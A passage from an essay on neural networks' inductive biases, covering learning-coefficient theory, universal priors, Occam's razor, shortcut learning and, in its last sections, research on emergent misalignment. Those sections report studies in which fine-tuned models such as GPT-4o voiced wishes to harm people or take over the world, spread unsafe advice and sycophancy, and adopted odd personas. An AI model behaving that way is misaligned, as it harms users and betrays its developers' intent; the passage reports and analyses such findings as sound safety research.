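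The objection is correct as far as it goes. For example, a solution with loss $u^2$ near its minimum has a learning coefficient of $\lambda=1/2$. If we rewrite the model with a new parameter $s$, where $u=s^3$, the loss becomes $s^6$ and $\lambda$ falls to 1/6. The model can still compute exactly the same functions, but its posterior now favours the function at this solution more strongly. An engineer could use such changes to give a patternless table a low learning coefficient and $f(x)=x$ a high one. The resulting model would generalise terribly, but the free-energy formula would hold for it just as well.

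One reply is that the theory can help researchers work out which solution a particular network will be biased towards, and when that bias will change, even if it doesn't show that low-$\lambda$ solutions are good. Some evidence also connects $\lambda$ to more familiar kinds of simplicity. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) embeds the codes of Turing machines in a continuous space and relates the geometry around each code to the program's internal structure. Two programs that compute the same function can have different geometry, so a posterior may give more weight to one of them. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals et al., 2025) reports that estimates of the learning coefficient in the Pythia language models closely track how far those models can be compressed.

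These results make it more plausible that $\lambda$ measures something like description length in real networks. They don't show that the function people want is the one with the lowest $\lambda$, so they don't answer the main part of Skalse's criticism.

The formula also describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas real networks are trained with an optimiser. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the two are closely related if the gradient noise stays constant during training and is equally strong in every direction. Gradient noise generally has neither property, so applying the theory to a trained network requires separate evidence that the network behaves like a posterior sample.

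### From small networks to large pretrained models

There is some reason to expect the basic simplicity bias in networks of any size. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network is large enough to express nearly all the functions being considered, extra parameters should change $P(f)$ very little. Mingard and colleagues found that results for their small Boolean network closely matched calculations for infinitely wide networks. They conclude that width matters little to what they call the first-order question of why networks with so many parameters generalise at all.

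The second-order question is why some networks that generalise reasonably well do better than others. The researchers don't claim to answer it, but they suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces. Safety depends largely on these finer differences in generalisation, such as those between the copies of BERT that scored alike on the standard test.

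The direct evidence on optimisers also does not cover large models. Das and colleagues studied only ResNets on CIFAR-10, and list language model training among the most pressing extensions. Developers commonly train language models with Adam-type optimisers and weight decay, both of which removed most of the dependence on initial scale in the ResNets. But Fehlauer and colleagues measured differences between random seeds, which suggests that the starting point or the order of the data still has some effect.

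The volume hypothesis also doesn't apply neatly to large language models. Text is partly unpredictable, and a model trained on a vast amount of it never reaches zero error, so there is no set of perfectly fitting networks to sample from. The free-energy formula allows for imperfect fit, but it assumes a fixed model and growing data, while developers usually increase model size and data together.

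The prior is also hard to measure. Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability of each function by training a small network up to a million times, but nobody can train a frontier model that many times. Fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a language model how to behave, starts from pretrained weights. The prior that matters at that stage comes mostly from pretraining, so we can learn almost nothing about it by drawing random weights.

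## What would make a prior the right one

People might judge a prior by at least three standards. A prior meets the predictive standard if a learner that starts from it predicts the world accurately. It meets the reflective standard if it agrees with what people would believe after weighing the evidence carefully and correcting their mistakes. It meets the low-harm standard if the errors it leads to do little damage.

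A prior can meet the predictive standard and fail the other two. Suppose a hospital trains a network to review prescriptions, using 100,000 past prescriptions that pharmacists approved or rejected. The network's prior favours functions that imitate pharmacists over functions that work out whether a dose is safe. The two nearly always agree, but the pharmacists' handbook contains a misprint that makes the limit for one rare drug ten times too high, so they have been approving overdoses of it.

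On the next 100,000 prescriptions, the network predicts the pharmacists' decisions correctly 99.98% of the time, including their approvals of overdoses. Its prior is excellent by the predictive standard. But if the hospital treats the outputs as verdicts on safety, those approvals are wrong, because the pharmacists would call the doses dangerous if they saw the misprint. The network's 20 wrong predictions are also dangerous, because each time it approves an adult dose for a newborn. A network that wrongly rejected 100 prescriptions for vitamin tablets would make five times as many wrong predictions and do far less harm.

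More data of the same kind would teach the network the misprint more thoroughly, and the labels don't record how much damage each mistake would do. Finding out what people would believe on reflection is also hard, although the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a method that relies on human judgements of background assumptions. Most of the mathematics concerns the predictive standard.

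### A bound on total error

Suppose that a predictor $\nu$ gives a probability to each observation in a sequence $x$ before seeing it. Probabilities multiply and logarithms add, so its total loss on the sequence is

$$L(\nu,x)=\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)},$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability it gave to the whole sequence. Now take a list of predictors $\nu_1,\nu_2,\dots$ with positive weights $w_i$ that add up to at most 1, and combine them into the mixture $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\nu_i(x)$. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so $\xi(x)\ge w_i\nu_i(x)$ for each $i$. Therefore

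$$L(\xi,x)-L(\nu_i,x)=\log_2\frac{\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

In Solomonoff induction, a program of $\ell$ bits has a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so the right-hand side is $\ell$. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any program, including the one that turns out to predict best, by at most the program's length in bits. For example, if a 20-bit program gives a probability of 90% to each of 1,000 observations, its total loss is about 152 bits and the mixture's is at most about 172 bits.

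The derivation requires no assumptions about where the data come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out. If some program predicts the sequence perfectly, the bound also means that a learner choosing between two outcomes can guess wrong at most $\ell$ times, provided it always guesses the one to which it assigns the higher probability, because each wrong guess loses it at least one bit.

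*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) shows that a prior can favour short programs without being designed to. Suppose that all 100-bit programs have equal weight. If a computation needs only 20 of those bits, the other 80 can take any values, so at least $2^{80}$ of the $2^{100}$ programs perform it. Together they have at least $2^{-20}$ of the total weight, the same lower bound as under Solomonoff's weighting. Spare units in a wide network have the same effect.

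No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a general reason in 1963, which Sterkenburg presents in a short form. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it by calculating its prediction at each step and then choosing whichever bit the predictor considered no more likely than the other. The predictor's loss is at least one bit at every step, while a rival that runs this program predicts the sequence perfectly. The predictor's excess loss therefore grows without limit, so no computable predictor can have a fixed bound on its excess loss against every computable rival.

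Bushnaq also derives a computable version, in which programs have limited length, memory and running time. The same argument works, but it compares the mixture only with programs inside those limits. If prediction requires more computation than the limits allow, the bound is of little use.

### What a constant of 1,000 bits allows

Suppose that a universal prior $P$ has the constant $c=2^{-1000}$ relative to a rival $Q$, so that $P$'s total loss exceeds $Q$'s by at most 1,000 bits. How much this guarantees depends on the number of predictions. If $Q$ predicts a sequence of binary outcomes perfectly, the worst cases are these:

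| Predictions | Largest average loss for $P$ | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 bits | Giving each actual outcome a probability of about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | Doing no better than coin flips |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 bits | Almost perfect prediction on average |

We can also read the constant as a handicap in the odds. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with $2^{-1000}$ times the weight of a false one. If every observation is twice as probable under the true hypothesis, the odds become even after 1,000 observations. But if the two hypotheses agree on all the training inputs, more examples of the same kind never reduce the handicap.

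One thousand bits is only 125 bytes, or a line or two of code, and translating between programming languages can add a much larger constant. Even a constant that large has little effect on average accuracy over the trillions of word fragments in a language model's training data. But the inputs that matter most for safety may be few, and the bound allows the entire excess to fall on one of them.

### A version for neural networks

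Bushnaq applies the same reasoning to a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are the settings of a network's weights. Let the prior be uniform over a bounded region $W$, and let $\theta^*$ be any setting in $W$ that predicts well. A real-valued setting has zero volume, so the derivation needs some tolerance. For $\epsilon>0$, let $M_\epsilon$ be the set of weights whose log probabilities for every label are within $\epsilon$ bits of those of $\theta^*$, on every possible input. The cost of specifying the good predictor is then

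$$C_\epsilon=\log_2\frac{\text{volume of }W}{\text{volume of }M_\epsilon}.$$

The learner's probability for a set of labels is the average, over all of $W$, of the probabilities that the individual settings give. Leaving out every setting outside $M_\epsilon$ can only lower this average. Each setting inside $M_\epsilon$ gives each label at least $2^{-\epsilon}$ times the probability that $\theta^*$ gives it. For $n$ labels,

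$$\xi(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})\;\ge\;\frac{\text{volume of }M_\epsilon}{\text{volume of }W}\;2^{-n\epsilon}\;p_{\theta^*}(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}),$$

and taking negative logarithms gives

$$L(\xi)\le L(\theta^*)+C_\epsilon+n\epsilon.$$

$C_\epsilon$ replaces the length of the program. A smaller tolerance reduces the last term but raises $C_\epsilon$, so the best tolerance depends on how much data there is. The argument also works for other priors, such as Gaussian ones, with prior probability in place of volume.

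The single unit with 27 settings illustrates the penalty. Its settings are discrete, so the calculation needs no tolerance. Twelve of the settings compute "always 0", which gives that function a penalty of $\log_2(27/12)$, or about 1.2 bits. Only one setting computes AND, so its penalty is about 4.8 bits. No setting computes XOR, so its penalty is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing if XOR is the true function.

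Standard singular learning theory assumes that every input is an independent draw from one distribution. Bushnaq's derivation takes the inputs as given and does not depend on how they were chosen. This works because $M_\epsilon$ contains only settings that match $\theta^*$ on all possible inputs. The inequality therefore holds for every sequence of inputs, including one that changes from photographs of animals outdoors to photographs taken indoors.

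In singular learning theory, a setting instead counts as close to a solution if the two have similar average loss on the training distribution. If that distribution produced only the inputs 4, 8 and 11, $f(x)=x$ and the cubic from the modulo-19 example would count as equally good, although they differ at 0. They would not match under Bushnaq's definition, which is stricter, so fewer settings satisfy it and the bound is looser. An engineer who knows that some inputs will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can leave them out of the definition and get a tighter bound.

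The bound limits the total error, but much of that error can still come after the inputs change. Suppose that AND is the true function and the single unit is a Bayesian learner. It sees the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) first, and its error on them totals about 1.1 bits. It is then confidently wrong at (1,1), the only input where AND differs from "always 0". It gives the correct output a probability of only 1/13, which adds another 3.7 bits of error. The total is exactly $\log_2 27$, or about 4.8 bits, which the bound allows.

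The learner would avoid repeating the mistake only because it receives the correct label and updates. A deployed network with fixed weights doesn't get that correction. Like singular learning theory, the bound describes a Bayesian learner rather than a network trained by gradient descent.

Nobody yet knows how large $C_\epsilon$ is for real networks. Bushnaq asks whether it grows as $\lambda'\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ for small tolerances, with $\lambda'$ analogous to the learning coefficient. If it does and $\lambda'=10$, the best tolerance gives a total excess of about 109 bits for 10,000 labels and 175 bits for a million, so the average excess per label quickly becomes tiny. He suggests that the sampling methods used to estimate the learning coefficient might also work for $\lambda'$. Comparing $\lambda'$ with the ordinary coefficient would then indicate how much harder it is to learn a function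 that holds on all inputs.

Bushnaq states two conjectures about how this kind of learning compares with learning over programs, neither of which he has proved:

- A learner that mixes time- and memory-limited programs does almost as well as the Bayesian network. Its extra loss is at most the cost of the network's good setting plus the number of bits needed to describe the architecture as a program, apart from the tolerance.
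- The Bayesian network does almost as well as any such program. Its extra loss is at most the program's length plus the number of bits needed to specify, in the network's weights, a simulator for the computer that runs the program.

He expects something like the conjecture about programs imitating networks to be true, since a computer with enough time can simulate any network. He thinks the conjecture about networks imitating programs is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of an architecture includes families of polynomials, for example, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials resembles one over programs. That conjecture might still hold for networks that can simulate a general computer, such as transformers (the architecture of most language models) that write out intermediate steps. He first thought this ability would be enough, but he could not complete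 the proof. If both conjectures held for an architecture, using it instead of programs would matter little more than switching programming languages.

### The case for simplicity

These bounds are often taken to support Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. As an argument about the right prior, the case needs roughly four premises:

1. Which hypotheses are simple does not depend much on the language used to describe them.
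2. A learner with a universal prior succeeds whichever universal language defines its prior.
3. It succeeds because it favours simple hypotheses.
4. Practical learners can come close enough to this ideal to share its advantages.

#### Dependence on the language

The usual defence of language-independence is the invariance theorem. An interpreter lets any universal language run programs written in another, so the shortest descriptions of the same object in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter.

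Sterkenburg objects that this depends on the order of the choices. For two fixed languages, the difference in description length per observation goes to zero as the data grow. But once the data are fixed, someone can choose two languages whose description lengths for those data differ by any amount. The same is true of the probabilities that two universal priors give to a particular sequence. The theorem also doesn't ensure that the two priors' predictions eventually agree on every sequence.

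In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) accept that simplicity depends on the language, and regard this as unavoidable because learning also depends on it. For example, as far as anyone knows, no efficient method can always learn logical rules made of a few alternatives joined by "or" if it must write its answer in that form. A learner can find the same rules efficiently if it may write its answer as a list of conditions joined by "and".

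#### Bad universal priors

Requiring universality excludes very little in the short run. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the fact that mixing any computable prior into a universal one gives another universal prior. Suppose a mixture gives a weight of 1/1,000 to a universal prior and 999/1,000 to a predictor that is certain of the modulo-19 cubic. The mixture's loss exceeds the original prior's by at most 10 bits, so it is still universal. But after the three observations in that example, it gives $f(0)=9$ a probability of at least 99.9%.

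The damage is limited to those 10 bits in prediction, because the learner sees the correct answer and updates. Leike and Hutter show that no such limit applies to an agent that chooses its own actions. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which weights all computable environments by a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

In one construction, Leike and Hutter consider an agent that chooses 0 or 1 at each step, where only rewards in the first $m$ steps count. They redefine the universal computer so that every program begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each of these steps. If a step's bit is 1, the computer flips the agent's action before passing it to the environment. For each environment that rewards pressing a button at a given step, an equally weighted one now rewards leaving it alone. The agent's actions therefore don't affect its expected reward,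 and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Another of their priors assigns a high probability to the agent receiving zero reward forever if it ever departs from a chosen policy. The agent then follows the policy as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so. Since it never departs, it gets no evidence that this belief is false.

Leike and Hutter admit that the computer in the button example is unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and someone would have to redesign it if the agent lived longer. Their results show that the invariance theorem can't rule out such priors for agents, but not that ordinary programming languages lead to them. Leike and Hutter also see no agreed way to decide which programming languages are natural. Extra exploration can reduce the problem, but an agent that explores to correct its prior may do harm in the process.

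#### Whether simplicity does the work

Sterkenburg's main criticism is that the guarantee doesn't depend on simplicity. The proof uses only the inequality $\xi(x)\ge w_i\nu_i(x)$, which holds for any positive weights. He cites a theorem that the same set of universal priors results from feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine, feeding it random bits from certain other sources, or choosing computable weights directly. Only the coin-flip version gives the familiar weight of $2^{-\ell}$ to a program of $\ell$ bits. Since there are infinitely many programs, any prior must give most of them tiny weights, but this doesn't determine which should get large weights.

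A similar dispute concerns *Occam algorithms*, which Blumer and colleagues introduced in 1987. Such an algorithm sees $m$ independent examples of an unknown function whose description has $\ell$ bits. It returns a function that fits them all and has a description of at most $\ell^c m^\alpha$ bits, where $c\ge1$ and $0\le\alpha<1$. There are at most about $2^{\ell^c m^\alpha}$ functions that short. By the same reasoning as for random networks, the chance that at least one function with an error rate above $\epsilon$ fits all the examples is at most about

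$$2^{\ell^c m^\alpha}(1-\epsilon)^m,$$

which goes to zero as $m$ grows, because $m^\alpha$ grows more slowly than $m$.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that this calculation depends only on the number of candidates. On that view, an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers an equal number of the *most complex* functions, would have the same guarantee. He also argued that the approach tacitly assumes the class contains functions similar enough to the target to fit the data.

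Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that a learner must also have the target among its candidates. An Occam algorithm always does, because its length limit is never below $\ell$. A learner that doesn't know $\ell$ can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the limit step by step. It can't start with the longest and work down if descriptions can be arbitrarily long, because there is no longest one. A learner could use some other small set of candidates, but only if it already knew enough about the target to choose one that contains it.

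Their reply shows that the anti-Occam algorithm fails as a general method, but not that simple functions are more likely to be true. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms do not justify that belief. They see description length as a convenient way to order the candidates, and think any other discrete measure with a lowest value could in principle replace it. For AI, they think the important question is why the data people care about are so simple.

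Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that explanations of deep learning have overlooked that question. Classical learning theory connects the simplicity of a *class* of functions to a small gap between training error and test error. A class is simple in this sense if it cannot fit arbitrary data, however complex its individual functions are. A few very complex functions can therefore form a simple class. The functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ do not form a simple class, even though they have only one parameter, because they can fit arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

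According to newer accounts, networks generalise because they learn simple *individual* functions among the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation as robustly as the classical result does for classes of functions. They point out that bounds based on how far a trained network can be compressed are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the data.

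Their point also applies to Bushnaq's bound, which holds for every architecture, including ones that generalise very badly. The bound is useful only if some good predictor of the actual data has a low cost. One possible reason to expect this is that the world is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues find that hard to believe as a general claim. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. This seems less plausible for text gathered from the internet, because nobody arranged it for that purpose. Sterkenburg and colleagues don't endorse either explanation.

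#### Approximating the ideal

Some researchers treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical systems should approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives engineers any guidance, because for any computable learning method, one can design a universal machine and computing limits under which that method counts as an approximation. Every such approximation also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive.

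He says the same of the finding by Mingard and colleagues that small networks favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. He finds it interesting and possibly significant, but sees it as a fact about one particular bias. He thinks the next step is to find out which kinds of data suit that bias.

### Accessible information in place of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues measure the length of a description relative to the information the learner already has. Someone who knows nothing of *Hamlet* needs its full text, perhaps compressed, to specify the play. Someone who has memorised it, or knows where to find a copy, needs only the title. Ebtekar and colleagues call a method *accessible* if a short program can specify it using information the learner already has.

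Formally, they give a universal computer access to a store of information $q$, which might be a snapshot of the internet. Let $M^q$ be the universal prior over programs that can consult $q$, and let $\mu_p$ be the predictor defined by some code $p$. They prove that, for any data $x$,

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+\text{constant},$$

where $M^{p,q}$ can consult both $p$ and $q$, and the constant depends only on the computer. The logarithm is the number of bits that access to $p$ would save in predicting $x$. A rival can thus be much better than $M^q$ only if its code contains information about the data that is missing from $q$. A program with next year's sports results written into it would win easily, but nobody can write it today.

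This is tighter than a bound based on length. A rival's code might include infinitely many random bits, which would make its description infinitely long, but those bits don't add to the logarithm if they are unrelated to the data.

It also gives a reason to prefer $f(x)=x$ to the cubic in the modulo-19 example. A programmer who has seen only $f(4)=4$ could easily write a rule that settles on $f(x)=x$. Singling out the cubic before all three observations are in would be harder, because the instructions for finding it would have to contain about as much information as the observations. The same reasoning applies to languages. If a learner has access to a more suitable language, that language's interpreter is already in $q$, and the learner needs only enough bits to locate it.

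This is a good reply to the objection that the language is arbitrary, because it replaces a choice of language with a fact about what the learner has available. It does so by defending the weaker claim that no realistic alternative will do much better than $M^q$. Ebtekar and colleagues don't say that accessible hypotheses are likely to be true or that $M^q$ will predict accurately. Their theorem also allows unlimited computing time, so it leaves open which hypotheses a learner with a fixed amount of computing time should favour. They don't claim to have shown that real networks have such a prior, and they regard it as an open question whether the bias towards functions that narrow networks can compute extends to short programs in general.

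Accessibility doesn't ensure that a learner meets the reflective or low-harm standards either. In the hospital, the misprinted handbook is part of the available information, so a short program can consult it and predict which overdoses the pharmacists will approve. A learner using $M^q$ would quickly learn the misprint and have very little excess loss, and a hospital that relied on its outputs would keep approving the overdoses.

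## What trained networks prefer when the data leave a choice

Suppose the hospital removed every prescription for the drug with the misprinted limit, and the pharmacists had made no other mistakes. "Approve what a pharmacist would approve" and "approve what is safe" would then fit the remaining prescriptions equally well. A training set is *ambiguous* when at least two rules fit it equally well. Training accuracy can't show which of those rules the network learned, so someone has to test the network on inputs where the rules disagree, such as overdoses of the missing drug.

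Strictly speaking, almost every training set is ambiguous, as the count of modulo-19 functions shows. The interesting cases are those where a network could plausibly learn more than one of the rules that fit the data.

### Two ways to fail the test

A network that gives wrong answers on such a test may be unable to apply the intended rule to new inputs, or it may be competently following another rule. Scoring its answers against both rules helps to tell which. Suppose the hospital tests its network on 100 overdoses that a pharmacist using the misprinted handbook would approve. If the network approves about half with no pattern, it is following neither rule. If it approves all 100, it scores 0% on safety and 100% on imitation, which would be very unlikely if its errors were random.

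The BERT copies that scored close to 0% on sentences with the subject and object swapped were probably a case of the second kind, since random guessing would have scored about 50% and relying only on shared words would have scored 0%.

Even a perfect score on the unintended rule doesn't identify that rule uniquely, because a third rule may give the same answers on the test. But competent pursuit of a wrong rule is usually the more dangerous failure, since all of the system's skill then serves the wrong end. (A deceptive model would be an extreme case.)

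### Shortcuts in images and games

Image classifiers provided early examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known task in which a network classifies birds as water birds or land birds. Most of the water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, so the network can predict the labels from the bird or from the background. A network that relies on the background misclassifies a water bird photographed on land. Researchers call a feature a *shortcut* if, like the background here, it is easy to extract and predicts the label in training but not elsewhere.

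Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made images in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually chose the animal that matched the texture, while people usually chose the one that matched the shape.

Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in a reinforcement learning agent. They trained it on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still play the game, jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies.

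These results show which rule the agent learned, but they give little evidence about why. Running right is arguably a simpler rule than finding a coin, and the agent can use it from the start of a level, before any coin comes into view.

### When more data favour a richer rule

Marty and colleagues offer a more quantitative account, based on compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ training images as briefly as possible. One way is to send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed where the rule predicts poorly. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the expected length of the message for a rule $p$ is

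$$L(p)+N\,D(p).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the rule's description length, and $D(p)$ is the KL divergence from the true label probabilities to those the rule gives, which is the average number of extra bits per label. The account assumes that a network learns the rule with the lowest total.

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data. A cheap but inaccurate rule A therefore gives way to a more expensive and more accurate rule B at

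$$N=\frac{L(B)-L(A)}{D(A)-D(B)}.$$

Suppose a network could predict image labels from a colour, a shape or a watermark. In this example, with invented numbers, the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label. The shape rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per label. The watermark rule takes 11,000 bits and wastes nothing.

| Training images | Colour | Shape | Watermark | Cheapest rule |
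|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 11,000 | Colour |
| 50,000 | 15,100 | 3,500 | 11,000 | Shape |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 11,000 | Watermark |

The preferred rule switches from colour to shape at 3,600 images, and from shape to the watermark at 200,000. If shape is the intended rule, more data help at first but eventually do harm. The free-energy formula of singular learning theory gives similar switches, but its penalty for complexity grows with the logarithm of the number of examples.

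As in singular learning theory, more data will not make the network switch from one rule to the other if both fit the training distribution equally well. Another million CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not reward the agent any more for seeking the coin than for going right.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer. So did a watermark at the edge of the image, but a network could use it only by memorising many arbitrary patterns. One set of experiments pitted colour against shape, and another pitted shape against the watermark. To measure how much a trained network relied on a feature, the team shuffled that feature among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell.

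As the amount of training data grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape in the first set, and from shape to the watermark in the second. The first switch happened with less data when colour was less reliable, and the second took more data when there were more watermark patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations.

That is a strong result for a small task, but it depends on how the team measured $L(p)$. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the networks' excess error on new examples before they learned that feature. A rule therefore counts as simple if this kind of network learns it quickly. The account predicts when a network will switch rules but does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. It also considers only rules that use a single kind of feature,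 whereas the networks switched gradually, using mixtures of features near the switching points.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that human values are the more complex option in this kind of trade-off. Training might then favour a simpler, misaligned rule for some time, even if the data distinguish it from the intended one.

Pretraining changes which rules are easiest to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already absorbed structure that new rules can reuse, so it can learn complex rules from fewer examples. In a language model, the easiest rule to learn may therefore rely on a concept that is never mentioned in the fine-tuning data.

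### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. Both "write insecure code" and "harm the user" fit these data. On unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model's answers sometimes expressed a wish to hurt people or take over the world. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

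Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. So what the model learned depended on both the code and what the examples implied about the assistant writing it.

The usual scoring method is meant to exclude answers that are merely confused. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. In the version that Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) use in *An Emergent Mirage*, an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They found no strong sign that the fine-tuned models had also become more likely to comply with openly harmful requests, so the change isn't just a weaker tendency to refuse.

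*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when researchers regrade the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that this rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability.

### How well the result replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds, and compared the answers to 240 unrelated prompts. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), gave significantly worse answers after fine-tuning on insecure code with both seeds. Larger models generally showed a larger effect (correlation 0.67).

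In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant. Schreiber and Goldstein call this pattern "solve-then-generalize", in which the model seems to learn the narrow rule first and move to the broader one as training continues. A smaller effect could already have been present at those checkpoints without being statistically significant.

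Other runs followed a "generalize-first" pattern. In one run of DeepSeek's base model, truthfulness on a standard test fell as the model learned to write insecure code, so no checkpoint had learned the task without becoming less truthful. When the team trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Some of this misalignment may not be generalisation, because many of the test prompts concern harm and safety, which reckless medical advice already involves.

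So the figure of two models in 12 is better evidence about insecure code than about narrow fine-tuning in general. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

A network's behaviour depends on the format of its training data as well as the content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Such format changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, although the content was the same.

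Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were also much longer than the risky ones, so the model could have been responding to either content or length. Once the team matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again.

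Training on good answers can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. Researchers therefore need to compare a model trained on harmful data with one trained on similar harmless data, as Betley and colleagues did, because fine-tuning of any kind may cause some of the misalignment.

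### Why training prefers the general rule

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why fine-tuning doesn't produce the narrow rule. To test whether the network could represent that rule, they trained a model on bad medical advice while penalising the KL divergence between its answers and the original model's on other subjects. The model learned to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, so a narrow solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't reach it.

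They then compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. *Efficiency* is how low the training loss gets for a weight change of a given size. *Stability* is how little the loss rises when that change is perturbed. The general solution did better on both.

A Bayesian learner with a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights would also favour the general solution, because it needs a smaller change and occupies a larger volume of weight space. But these measures only describe the general solution's advantage and don't explain why "be harmful" needs a smaller and more robust change than "be harmful about medicine".

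Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning rate schedule when training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They found no run that was meaningfully better aligned than another at an equal or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, though the experiment varied only the schedule and could have missed solutions that need a different objective.

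Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely broad behaviour follows narrow behaviour. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice in one domain, and recorded how often they gave unsafe answers in that domain and in others. After a *probit* transform, which turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1, these rates lay close to a straight line, and roughly the same line fitted all five models. For medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97% of the variance.

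The slope of the line measures how much misbehaviour spreads for a given amount of narrow learning. For Qwen2.5-14B, neither changing the weight decay nor switching between full fine-tuning and LoRA, a method that restricts the change in the weights to a few dimensions, altered the slope by more than 0.13. The choice of layers to train mattered more. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If both unsafe rates started at 50% and the medical rate rose to 84%, those slopes would take the do-it-yourself rate to 74% and 64%.

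These results make it less likely that ordinary regularisation selects the general rule. If the size of the weight change were decisive, one might expect stronger weight decay to make the behaviour spread more. The headline figure overstates how exact the shared line is. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the line to predict the unsafe rates of a model they had left out, it typically accounted for 67% of the variance. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), because it spread almost completely in either case.

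### Weird generalisation

Harmless data can also produce broad generalisation. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the model took on a broad 19th-century persona and would, for instance, describe the telegraph as a recent invention. The same paper reports that the effect was much weaker in open models.

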